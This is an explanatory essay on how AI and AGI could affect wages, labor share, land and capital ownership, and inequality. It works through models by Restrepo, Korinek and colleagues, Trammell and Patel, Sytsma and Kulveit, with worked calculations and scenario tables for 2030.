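Jones and Tonetti estimated automation rates of 1.7 percent a year for private business and 4.2 percent for the computer industry. According to this table, both rates would be safe for workers. But the calculation assumes that people invest 56 percent of output. If they invested only 20 percent, the stock of machines couldn't keep growing, and without other technological progress even slow automation would eventually bring wages down to what a machine earns.

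If human tasks have a maximum complexity, full automation happens on a definite date, and wages collapse no matter how much people save. The main reason to take this assumption seriously is that the brain's computing power is finite. In a simulation where full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three.

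Wages can also collapse without AGI. In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large part of the work but leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse early on and start to recover around the ninth year, once there are enough machines to make people scarce again. Someone living through the first few years could easily conclude that human work had permanently lost its value.

These are wages for identical workers. Korinek and Suh also consider workers who differ in the hardest task they can do. In that case, a shrinking group who can do the hardest tasks can earn more and more, while everyone else earns only what it costs to have a machine do the same work. Even if the average wage rises, hardly anyone may earn close to it.

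### Output when AI can do all the work

Restrepo starts where that race ends, with AI that can do everything and compute that keeps growing. Suppose it takes 20 units of compute to replace an hour of human work, and one unit of compute produces $2 of output. A worker's value follows in three steps:

1. AI already does some of every essential kind of work, so compute can move freely from one kind to another.
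2. A person who works for an hour frees 20 units of compute for use elsewhere.
3. Those 20 units produce $40 of output, so a competitive wage is $40 an hour.

For the whole economy, this means

Y = p × (Q + α × L)

where Q is compute, L is hours of human work, α is the compute needed to replace an hour of work, and p is what a unit of compute produces. Before AGI, people and computers needed each other, and more of one made the other more valuable. Now each simply adds to the total.

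With 100 people at work and 2,000 units of compute, output is $8,000 an hour and workers receive half of it, a wage of $40 an hour each. With 200,000 units, output is $404,000 an hour and workers receive 1 percent, but the wage is still $40.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs more and more of as it grows, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality, crafts and academic economics may be supplementary. AI eventually does at least part of all bottleneck work, but some supplementary jobs may stay entirely human. Those jobs stay human because people do them for less than AI would cost, so they can't pay more than $40 an hour either.

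Wages can still rise if AI improves technology, because p then rises too. With the earlier estimate of how quickly ideas become harder to find, wages in Restrepo's model grow about a third as fast as compute. If compute grows by 30 percent a year, wages grow by roughly 10 percent and output by 40 percent. After 20 years, wages would be almost seven times as high, but a labor share that started at 10 percent would have fallen below 0.1 percent.

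Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't lose from AGI if compute and labor are the only scarce inputs. Under that assumption, 1 percent of the workforce could move to an island, keep using the old methods, and produce as much per person as before AGI. Competitive firms would set up such an island if those workers produced more there than they add to the AGI economy, so total wages in the AGI economy can't be lower than they were before.

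This protects total wages, but not the wages of any particular worker. A surgeon may earn a lot today because nothing else can do the job, but that premium disappears as soon as AI can. Restrepo finds that wages drop suddenly like this if know-how is what limits automation. If compute is the limit, total wages rise smoothly, though workers in some occupations are still worse off for a while.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

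Economists often answer fears about AGI with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Even if AI is better than people at everything, its advantage is larger in some tasks than in others, so people can specialize in the work where their disadvantage is smallest. In an earlier example, replacing an hour of bookkeeping took 10 units of compute and replacing an hour of looking after toddlers took 2,000. People should look after toddlers, because that frees far more compute for other uses. As long as compute has other uses, somebody will pay people to do this work.

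The principle of comparative advantage is correct, and it gives a good reason to think people would still have useful work to do. But it doesn't guarantee that wages stay above any particular level. Suppose better AI cuts the compute needed for an hour of toddler care from 2,000 units to 50. People still have a comparative advantage in child care, but an hour of their work is now worth 97.5 percent less compute.

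Whether these people become poor depends on what else gets cheaper. Suppose an hour's wage used to buy 20 meals and now buys 50 units of compute. If a meal takes 100 units to produce, the wage now buys half a meal. If AI also improves at making meals, and each takes only 2.5 units, the wage still buys 20. People who live on wages do well if AI gets better at making the things they buy at least as quickly as it gets better at replacing them.

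Restrepo explains why AI can't leave any essential work entirely to people for long. The number of people is roughly fixed, so the supply of whatever only they did would stay fixed while everything else grew. Its price would rise until using AI became worthwhile. So AI and people wouldn't stay completely specialized, unlike the two countries in Ricardo's best-known example. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country may likewise make both goods, and its costs then set the price of each.

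Horses kept a comparative advantage in pulling things after tractors arrived, but on many farms their work was worth less than the cost of the land that grew their feed.

### Add land

Restrepo's argument assumes an island that needs only people. If the islanders also need farmland, they have to outbid the AGI economy for it, and Restrepo acknowledges that the argument then fails.

Cunningham's *Taking AGI Literally* has a small model that shows how large the effect can be. Output comes from land and labor, σ is 0.5, and AI workers are as good as human ones:

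Y = 1 / (1/land + 1/labor)

There is one unit of land and one unit of human labor. Then nine units of AI labor arrive:

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Human wage | 0.25 | 0.008 |
| Human workers' share of income | 50% | 1% |
| AI owners' share | 0% | 8% |
| Landowners' share | 50% | 91% |

With ten times as much labor on the same land, output rises by 82 percent, but the wage falls by 97 percent because another worker adds almost nothing to output.

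The model exaggerates how much land matters at the start. Landowners in the model initially receive half of all income, whereas natural resources receive around 5 percent of income worldwide. Starting land's share at 5 percent delays the fall in wages but doesn't prevent it. If σ stays at 0.5, ten times as much labor still cuts the wage by about half, and a hundred times as much cuts it by 97 percent.

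A higher σ helps much more. If σ is 1 and land always gets 5 percent of income, ten times as much labor lowers the wage by only 11 percent, and a hundred times as much lowers it by 21 percent. Fairly ordinary technological progress could make up for either drop.

Technology that saves land would completely reverse the result. If better crops, taller buildings and more efficient solar panels made each acre ten times as productive, the wage in Cunningham's model would return to 0.25 and output would be 5. But land-saving technology has to keep up with the growth of AI labor. If it made land only five times as productive, the wage would recover only to 0.11.

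History is encouraging, since farming now needs much less land for the same output and natural resources receive a far smaller share of income than they once did. Restrepo also expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. But the earlier changes took centuries, and AI labor might multiply in a decade. Land could also be plentiful overall but scarce where people live or where companies want to build power plants.

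Korinek and Suh find that wages can fall even if there are always harder tasks for people, when production also depends on a factor in fixed supply. In their simulation, where that factor receives 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years people earn only what machines do. The scarce factor limits how many machines are worth building, so investment doesn't keep up with automation. The simulation includes no technological progress apart from automation, and Korinek and Suh say that they haven't modeled fixed factors and automated research together. That combination probably matters most for wages after AGI.

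Restrepo's reassurance holds only for wages and land income combined, which can't fall. In Cunningham's model, their total rises from 0.50 to 0.83. This helps a family that owns a farm, but not one that rents a flat.

### When customers want a person

The compute ceiling might not apply to some work because customers, like the grieving therapy client mentioned earlier, want a person to do it. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects a growing share of spending to go to what he calls the relational sector, where the human provider is part of what customers pay for. He compares this to the shift that moved 40 percent of the American workforce from farms to factories and offices.

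Restaurants offer some evidence. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* notes that customers have been able to order from a tablet or phone for more than a decade, yet the United States still has 1.9 million waiters. Official forecasters expect that number to fall by only 1 percent over the next decade. Olive Garden puts tablets on its tables and still sends a waiter to greet people. But calling the job fully automated "on paper" is an overstatement, because an ordering tablet can't carry plates. The number of waiters also doesn't show what they earn.

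Trammell examines the long run in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), beginning with the case for a high labor share. Suppose that satisfaction from machine-made goods (K) and human-provided ones (L) is

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human-provided ones no more than 1. That is a very mild preference for human work. Now keep L at 1 and let machines produce more:

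| Machine-made goods | Share of spending on human work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Someone who already has a warehouse full of clothes and appliances would rather have a concert ticket than a second full warehouse. Almost all spending can therefore end up going to human work, such as performing, even though people could live very well without that work.

Trammell nevertheless expects the labor share to fall toward zero. One reason is that other things besides human work stay scarce, such as beautiful beaches, historical artifacts and patented inventions, and their owners may collect the money instead. Mining already makes up 1.2 percent of US GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6 percent. People may also never have enough of some things machines provide, such as extra years of life. In a war or a lawsuit, each side wants more machines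 than the other, however many both have.

Human services also take up the customer's time. Someone who spends an evening at a concert by human performers can't spend it on anything else, and the alternatives will keep improving. Many people already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver, and if they are rich enough, they won't take the one with a driver even for free.

Trammell's best argument is that machines will invent new things to buy. As people in Mongolia grew richer, they bought cars and phones. An economist there in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on songs. Coca-Cola Original's share of US soda sales fell from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth today because other companies kept inventing new drinks. Trammell also cites a 2023 study by Joachim Hubmer, which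 finds that richer Americans spend a larger share of their budgets on labor-intensive goods. The US labor share has fallen anyway, because new technology kept creating uses for capital.

These analogies are persuasive for most products, but less so for human company. Nobody has yet had to choose between a friend and a perfect imitation of one, so soda sales are a poor basis for predicting which people would choose.

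This kind of demand would support the labor share only if people kept spending a large part of their extra income on human work as they became very rich, whatever else machines invented. They would also have to spend their income rather than invest it, because if robots build all the new factories and robots, none of the money invested goes to wages. An economy that invests 60 percent of its output then can't have a labor share above 40 percent, even if people spend the rest entirely on human work.

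Demand for human work is a much better argument for decent wages than for a high labor share, since a tiny share of an enormous output can still be a good income. The average wage could be misleading, though, because a few famous performers might earn most of the money.

Societies could also reserve certain jobs for people, such as those of judges, priests and lawmakers. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing. But the reservation might not last, because if AI judges were clearly fairer than human ones, it would be hard to defend letting humans decide people's freedom. Keeping enough work human to maximize wage growth would also eventually mean giving up almost all of the output that full automation could produce.

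### Who owns the capital

If wages become a minor part of income, what people live on will depend mostly on what they own. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) connects this to Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Most economists thought Piketty was wrong about the past, because extra tools are of little use without extra workers, so when the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. Trammell and Patel agree with these critics, but think AI will make Piketty right about the future because robots can work without people to operate them.

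The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the US, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

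The real outcome could be even more unequal, because people own different mixes of assets. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in housing, which probably gains little from automation. They own 1 percent of publicly traded stocks, while the richest 1 percent own 54 percent. Shares in young AI companies, which might gain the most, are often available only to large investors.

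Differences in saving would then widen the gap. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes, and one saves 80 percent of its capital income while the other saves 50 percent. After 30 years, the first family is about 1.5 times as rich as the second if capital earns 5 percent a year, and almost ten times as rich if it earns 30 percent.

Poor countries have been able to catch up with rich ones by combining imported machines with their underused labor. Trammell and Patel expect them to lose that advantage if labor no longer matters much. Owning natural resources would help only a little while those resources earn such a small share of world income.

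Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that capital's share of income could rise without reaching 100 percent. It could go from 40 to 70 percent and stop there. Albrecht argues that it can reach 100 percent only if capital grows forever or machines are perfect substitutes for people, which would make labor worthless. But perfect substitution doesn't necessarily make labor worthless, since Restrepo's formula assumes it and an hour of work is still worth $40. Even with perfect substitutes, the labor share reaches zero only if capital keeps growing.

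Albrecht is right that endless growth of capital is a demanding condition. Investors stop adding machines when the return no longer covers wear, obsolescence and a reward for waiting of 3 to 5 percent a year, by Albrecht's figure. Fast progress makes machines obsolete sooner. AI chips already lose about 30 percent of their value a year, according to an estimate cited by Trammell and Patel. At that rate, a machine would have to earn about 34 percent of its price each year to justify the investment. Land could also eventually push the return below that level.

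This objection matters less for inequality than for the labor share. If capital received 70 percent of income instead of 100, people without capital would still share a much smaller part of the total than they do now. Trammell and Patel say that wages could be very high in absolute terms, so their prediction is more about relative poverty than absolute poverty.

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it contradictory to imagine AI that can do everything while property law stays the same, according to Slashdot's summary, *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. Thompson also notes that people found new kinds of work when farm jobs disappeared. This precedent is weak because, with AGI, machines could do the new work too, except where customers wanted a person to do it.

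The point about property is much stronger. The blogger Zvi complains in *Dos Capital* that these debates often leave key assumptions unstated, and secure ownership is a good example. A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay argues that AI systems may end up owning most capital, because new kinds of assets would appear quickly and AI would understand them better than human investors could. In that case, owning shares today would give even the rich little protection.

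## Build scenarios for a given year

To forecast GDP in 2030, someone who assumes that AI can do half of all office work must also assume how soon AI will get there, how quickly firms will adopt it, and what will happen to the people it displaces. Korinek and colleagues put a number on each of these in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the September 2026 paper that is the source of the productivity calculation in the first section. They use these numbers to build three scenarios for the US economy at the start of 2030, which they call modest, substantial and extreme change.

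The paper's publisher, the Anthropic Institute, is part of Anthropic, an AI developer with a commercial interest in how powerful people think AI will become. Some of the starting values come from Anthropic's records of how people use its chatbot, Claude. This conflict of interest matters less than it would in a forecast, because Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and publish every input. Readers who distrust a number can change it in Anthropic's online tool, *What will our economic future look like?*, and see the economy that results.

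### The inputs

The model divides American workers into two groups. The cognitive group, 62 percent of the total, has management, professional, sales and office jobs. Everyone else, such as electricians and cooks, is in the other group, and AI does none of their work. (The split is by broad occupation, so nurses and shop assistants count as cognitive workers.)

Seven inputs then differ between the scenarios. The first three are the ones in the first section's TFP calculation:

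- Affected tasks, which AI can do or help with, start at 14 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026.
- Diffusion starts at 10 percent. In late 2025, 18 percent of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, but most of them used it for only a few tasks.
- The gain per task is in logarithms, so 0.30 means 35 percent more productive, and 0.80 means more than twice as productive. Field trials support values near the low end, while an estimate from conversations with Claude is 1.6, or about fivefold.
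- The automation share is the part of AI use that replaces a worker instead of helping one. About half of the use of Claude's chat service already looks like automation, as does about three quarters of its use through the interface for software developers.
- New tasks are the human tasks that appear for every ten that AI automates. An earlier study by Acemoglu and Restrepo put this at about ten from 1947 to 1987 and about five from 1987 to 2017.
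- Search effectiveness measures how well laid-off cognitive workers can look for jobs in the other group, compared with people who already belong to it. In normal times it is 17 percent.
- Hiring speed is the share of their missing workers that employers in the other group advertise for each month.

| Input in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected tasks | 20% | 30% | 50% |
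| Diffusion | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain (logarithm) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per ten automated | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Search effectiveness | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| Hiring speed per month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

The last row is the only one in which the extreme scenario is better for workers than the modest one. It assumes faster hiring, which lowers unemployment and partly offsets the other rows.

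An eighth input, the speed at which cognitive wages adjust, is the same in all three scenarios. If AI reduces the demand for accountants, a large enough pay cut would keep them all employed. Korinek and colleagues assume that wages close half of the gap to that lower level each year and that firms lay people off in the meantime. The laid-off accountants look for other work, mostly in occupations where they are at a disadvantage, and unemployment rises until employers there have hired them.

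To fill in the years before 2030, Korinek and colleagues draw S-shaped curves for affected tasks and diffusion through their 2026 and 2030 values. Multiplying the two gives the share of the country's work that AI does at each date:

| Date | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Start of 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17% |
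| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

### The results

Here is what the model gives for the start of 2030. GDP and wages are relative to an economy without AI, in which GDP grows by 2 percent a year.

| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage | 0 | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
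| Cognitive wage | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wage | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the average wage of people who still have a job rises by 9.7 percent. Total wages are just 0.5 percent higher than they would have been without AI, so nearly the whole increase in the average comes from dividing almost the same total among fewer workers. Almost all of the additional GDP goes to the owners of capital, whose income rises by 81 percent.

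Growth of 15 percent a year also couldn't last in this model. It comes mostly from AI quickly taking over new work, and in 2029 alone AI takes over 13 percent of the country's total. If the curves continued for another three years, AI would do about 57 percent of all work. It can do at most 62 percent, because it can only do cognitive tasks, so growth would have to slow considerably.

The unemployment figures depend heavily on how quickly cognitive wages adjust, and Korinek and colleagues say economists disagree about the speed. If wages adjusted immediately, overall unemployment in the extreme scenario would be 3.1 percent instead of 11.9 percent, but the cognitive wage would be 42 percent lower than without AI. If they adjusted very slowly, the cognitive wage would be 3 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. The model therefore estimates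 the total harm to cognitive workers much better than it predicts whether that harm will be low pay or lost jobs.

### Check the productivity figures by hand

The first section's formula for TFP works for all three scenarios:

TFP gain ≈ labor share × affected tasks × diffusion × gain

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 | 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 | 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 |
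| Result (logarithm) | 0.007 | 0.032 | 0.144 |
| Result in percent | 0.7% | 3.3% | 15.5% |
| Full model | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |

The check is close to the full model's result in the first two scenarios and about two points too high in the third. The formula assumes that tasks done by AI keep their original share of total spending. With σ at 0.5, as in the full model, that share shrinks as those tasks get cheaper, so further savings on them are worth less.

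GDP rises much more than TFP (32 percent against 13 percent in the extreme scenario) because investors build more machines, data centers and other capital. The capital stock ends up 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI, and all the additional capital has to be in place within three and a half years. By a standard growth calculation, additional capital contributes about two thirds of the extra GDP in the substantial scenario and about three quarters in the extreme one.

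This makes the supply of capital one of the most important assumptions in the paper, although it is the same in all three scenarios. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the return on capital. They admit this is more than past saving suggests, but they think compute is easier to finance and build than most capital. If the figure were 1 percent instead of 3, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9 percent lower than without AI. If investors supplied any amount of capital at today's return, the average wage would be 30 percent higher than without AI. So whether AI raises or lowers the average wage depends on how strongly the supply of capital responds to its return, which nobody has measured for a boom like this.

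### The cost of compensating the losers

Korinek and colleagues estimate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would make up for what cognitive workers lose in the extreme scenario. That is roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. The figure is easy to reproduce:

1. Without AI, cognitive workers earn 62.4 percent of all wages, and wages are 60 percent of GDP, so they earn about 37 percent of GDP.
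2. In the extreme scenario, their total pay is 31 percent lower. The loss equals 11.6 percent of what GDP would have been without AI.
3. GDP is 32.4 percent larger than that, so the loss is about 8.8 percent of actual GDP.

Korinek and colleagues say this transfer would leave the rest of the economy more than 20 percent ahead, but their own figures suggest about 50 percent. After the transfer, cognitive workers have what they would have had anyway, so the whole 32.4 percent goes to other workers and owners of capital, whose share of GDP was initially about 63 percent.

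The transfer could still be hard to arrange. Additional capital produces most of the gain, and the calculation leaves out that a tax on capital income would discourage people from supplying it. The calculation also compares kinds of income, not people, and many cognitive workers have shares or pensions that would gain from the boom.

Compensation could be harder to afford if AI were less powerful. In another calculation, Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's automation share, search difficulties and lack of new tasks, and assume that capital is slow to respond. GDP is then only 7.2 percent higher than without AI, and protecting cognitive workers' incomes would take 84 percent of that gain. A moderately useful technology that replaces many people could therefore cause worse political conflict than a far more productive one.

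### Capable AI that few people use

The model always multiplies affected tasks by diffusion. Suppose AI does 4 percent of the country's work in 2030, as in the modest scenario. It might be able to do 10 percent of the work, with people using it 40 percent of the time, or 50 percent of the work, with people using it 8 percent of the time. If the other inputs are the same, GDP, wages and unemployment are identical in both cases, so no one could distinguish them using aggregate economic data.

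If people started using AI for 60 percent of the tasks it can do, AI's share of work would rise from 4 to 6 percent in the first economy and from 4 to 30 percent in the second. The second economy could move from the modest scenario almost to the extreme one without any further progress in AI. To find out which economy we live in, we have to test what AI can do and separately measure how often people use it.

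The starting values in the paper don't fully separate capability from use. The 14 percent for affected tasks is supposed to describe capability, but it comes from data on which tasks people already use Claude for at work. If AI could already do 30 percent of the country's work in mid-2026, and people used it for about 5 percent of that work, AI would still be doing 1.4 percent of all work. The economy would look the same in 2026, but there would be much more room for a sudden rise.

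### What Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues also ran the model with the public's assumptions. In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. These are the answers for four of them:

| Task | AI can already do it | AI will be able to by 2030 (including already) | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
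| Write routine business emails and documents | 53% | 75% | 19% |
| Build and maintain a working software product | 24% | 58% | 27% |
| Run a small online business with no employees | 19% | 52% | 32% |
| Make a Nobel-level scientific discovery | 12% | 39% | 40% |

Other questions covered how much people will use AI for the tasks it can do, how much time it will save, whether it will replace workers or help them, and how long a displaced worker will need to find a job in a new occupation. The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030 and people to use it for 40 percent of what it can do. About half of that use would be automation. The median estimate for finding a new job was about eight months, compared with three in normal times.

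Korinek and colleagues converted each person's answers into inputs for the model. The median result, GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6 percent, almost exactly matches the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, the GDP gain ranges from 3 to 19 percent. Respondents did not forecast these outcomes directly, and the results include only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030.

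The close match with the substantial scenario is less impressive than it looks, because the survey didn't ask about new tasks, hiring speed, wage adjustment or the supply of capital, and the calculation takes all of these from that scenario. The survey also asked about time savings from "today's AI", but the calculation uses the answers as the gain for 2030. This is another way a scenario about the future can end up assuming today's limits.

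The capability figure depends even more on the wording. The median worker in a cognitive occupation expects AI to be capable of 71 percent of cognitive work by 2030, judging by answers about the eight tasks. When asked about their own working hours, the same group gives a median of 27 percent. At 27 percent, affected tasks would make up about 17 percent of the economy, less than in the modest scenario. People may underestimate how replaceable they are, or they may know things about their jobs that a list of eight tasks leaves out. I think both are probably true of many people, so the survey is better evidence of disagreement than of a public consensus on the substantial scenario.

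### Why "extreme" is still far from AGI

In the extreme scenario, AI does about half of today's cognitive work and none of the physical work. People still do 70 percent of the work they did before AI, measured by what it used to pay. The 34 percent rise in other workers' wages depends on this, because people become scarce in the jobs that machines can't do. With AGI, no such jobs would be left. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid advances in robotics and stop at 2030 largely for that reason.

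They also leave out most of the ways AI could speed up its own development. Faster research raises productivity in the model, but even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. New ideas don't make AI more capable in the model, so the explosive feedback discussed earlier can't occur. Anyone who expects that feedback has to enter higher values for affected tasks and the gain.

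The extreme scenario probably understates unemployment, because the model doesn't include a slump in demand. Laid-off office workers would eat out less, for example, and restaurants would then lay off cooks and waiters. The model also assumes that displaced workers who find a job in the other group immediately earn the full wage there. In reality, displaced workers who find new jobs typically lose 10 to 20 percent of their pay, and those who change occupations lose the most.

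The table also omits catastrophic risks and financial crises. A reader can't add these costs afterwards, because a financial crisis in 2028, for example, would also reduce the investment that produces most of the extra GDP.

### Other ways to design scenarios

Instead of choosing three sets of inputs, Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report from the research organization RAND, compares two extremes and draws the inputs at random. In Tool World, AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI can do anyone's job at least as well as a person, and firms can run more AI agents if they buy more compute. The amount of labor in Agent World is

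Labor = people + ω × agents, with agents = χ × compute

where ω is the number of workers one agent can replace and χ is the number of agents that one unit of compute can run. Sytsma draws ω from a range of 1 to 10. For χ, the highest value is a thousand times the lowest. Investment in compute ranges from 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP.

From 2025 to 2045, Agent World grows faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, but the median gap is 2.6 points. In different places, the report gives Agent World's GDP in 2045 as three, 3.6 or nearly four times Tool World's. A gap of 2.6 points over 20 years would make it only about 1.7 times as large, so a minority of very fast simulations must be raising the average a lot. Tool World grows faster in about 2 percent of the simulations, because agents are inefficient and compute is scarce. This doesn't mean that Tool World has a 2 percent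 chance of growing faster, since nobody knows how likely the values in each range are.

Sytsma acknowledges that much of the gap follows from the setup, since the human population limits growth in Tool World but not in Agent World. The simulations are more informative about what determines the size of the gap. It depends most on the number of agents that a unit of compute can run and the share of GDP that society invests in compute.

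Agent World's growth averages only about 4 to 6 percent a year, far below the 15 percent of the extreme scenario, even though AI can do much more in Agent World. The 15 percent is for a single year of very rapid adoption, while Agent World's figure is an average over two decades in which agents are often scarce. Readers comparing scenarios from different models therefore have to look at the dates, the amount of AI and what it can do, rather than the scenario names.

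A more serious problem is that Tool World combines two very different situations, because its AI is "never allowed (or never able)" to replace people. If AI can replace people but the law forbids it, firms have a strong incentive to evade the law or move abroad. Sytsma estimates that the benefits of staying in Tool World until 2045, such as greater safety, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP to justify the lost growth. That comparison makes sense only if AI is able to replace people, since otherwise there is nothing to decide. The estimate also assumes that Agent World is safe and that the transition costs nothing, so it is probably too high.

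To avoid this confusion, a designer can vary policy separately from capability. Two levels of capability and two policies give four scenarios:

| | Current policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| AI does 10% of work | A | B |
| AI does 40% of work | C | D |

Comparing C with D shows what the policy achieves when AI is powerful, and comparing A with C shows the effect of AI if policy stays the same. With only A and D, an analyst could not tell which change caused the difference. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* partly follows this approach. Its five scenarios fall into three groups, in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off. Other uncertainties, such as how far countries cooperate, vary within the groups.

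The Windfall Trust, an organization that works on the economics of AI, has used scenarios mainly to get people to discuss policy. At a workshop in Washington described in its *Brief #13*, more than 40 participants had to imagine that by 2030 growth had nearly doubled and underemployment had risen from 8 to 14 percent. Starting from outcomes like these is a reasonable way to discuss what governments should do, but it leaves out what AI would have to be capable of to produce them. The scenario therefore can't be evidence that such an economy is plausible.

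In July 2026, the Windfall Trust held another workshop with Partnership on AI, a group that brings together AI companies, unions and civil society organizations. This one used two scenarios for 2030. According to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*, disruption in the "Slow" scenario is gradual and takes the form of shorter hours and unstable earnings, while in the "Fast" scenario jobs disappear more quickly than new ones arise. Neither scenario includes policy. The 46 participants had to find actions worth taking in 2026 whichever scenario came true.

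Scenarios can also start from what companies spend. In a paper described by the Windfall Trust, Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter use investment by the five largest cloud companies, which was about $380 billion in 2025 and which they expect to reach $1.09 trillion in 2027. For that investment to be rational, the AI sector's productivity has to rise by about 170 percent. GDP would then be 5 percentage points higher by 2030, or up to 58 points higher if further productivity booms followed in 2029 and 2030. This method gives estimates for specific years without guessing how many tasks AI can do. But the estimates reflect what companies must believe to justify their spending, so they are too high if the companies are building too much because each fears falling behind the others.

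### Useful and decorative scenarios

A set of scenarios is useful if people would act differently in one than in another, or if they learn that the same action makes sense in all of them. Participants in the July workshop reached some conclusions of each kind. Partnership on AI reports that those in the US discussions generally wanted more training in both the Slow and Fast futures. Those discussing the rest of the world were more likely to see training as relevant to the Slow future, and leaned toward public investment and social protection in the Fast one. Many also worried that none of their proposals were large enough for the Fast future, a problem they might have missed if they had planned only for the Slow one.

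The three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues are less helpful for choosing policies, because none of the inputs is a policy. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) quotes Peter McCrory, one of the paper's authors, as saying that the scenarios "are not predetermined". But to estimate the effect of a retraining program, for example, a reader has to guess how much it would raise search effectiveness and then rerun the model.

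The scenarios are especially useful because people can find out before 2030 which one is closest to reality. GDP alone would reveal this slowly. By the paper's approximate formulas, GDP at the start of 2028 is only about 2 percent higher in the substantial scenario than in the modest one, and a mild recession could hide that difference. The scenarios' inputs are more informative, because surveys can measure how often people use AI and experiments can measure how much time it saves. If AI is doing 7 percent of the country's work in January 2028, the modest scenario is wrong, and anyone who planned around it still has two years to prepare for something closer to the extreme one.

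## Check what the model leaves unchanged

A model can assume that AI does all human work and still keep the consumers, laws and companies of today's economy. This is mostly harmless in scenarios that stop in 2030, but much riskier in a model of an economy with AGI, because AI that could do every job might also own property, run companies and change what people want.

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit thinks economists make this mistake routinely. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (Kulveit, 2026) describes economic modeling as reducing a very complicated world to about ten numbers and a few equations. The mathematics is usually right, so a reader learns little by checking it. Nearly everything depends on what the economist left out, and some of those choices are so safe in a human economy that nobody writes them down. Kulveit concludes that most models of the economy after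 AGI are irrelevant or misleading.

Kulveit accepts two ways of working. An economist can follow every consideration that might reverse the result, even into politics and military technology, or can answer a small question and mark clearly where the answer applies. Trammell and Korinek took the second route in an older version of their review. They wrote that AI could transform market structure and the geopolitical balance of power, and then limited themselves to growth, wages and the labor share. Kulveit objects when economists answer the small question and let readers take it for a forecast. Suppose an analysis depends on ten unstated assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being right. The chance that all ten hold is

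0.6^10 ≈ 0.006

or 0.6 percent.

This calculation gives too low an estimate because it treats the assumptions as independent and supposes that the conclusion fails if any one of them is false. For example, a government strong enough to protect property might also keep markets competitive. And if a particular conclusion depends on only three of the ten assumptions, its chance rises to 22 percent. It therefore helps to identify which conclusions depend on each assumption.

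### Only people consume

In nearly every economic model, production ultimately serves human consumption. Company profits go to people, who spend them. AI systems that had money and goals of their own could spend money too. They probably wouldn't buy things like movie tickets, but they could fund ambitious projects, and an economy can run well on that kind of spending. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, points out that some people also prefer to spend their money this way, as Jeff Bezos does on rockets.

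Output can therefore keep growing without human consumers, but growth no longer necessarily makes people richer. If output grows by 30 percent a year and the share of it that people consume shrinks by 30 percent a year, human consumption falls by 9 percent a year.

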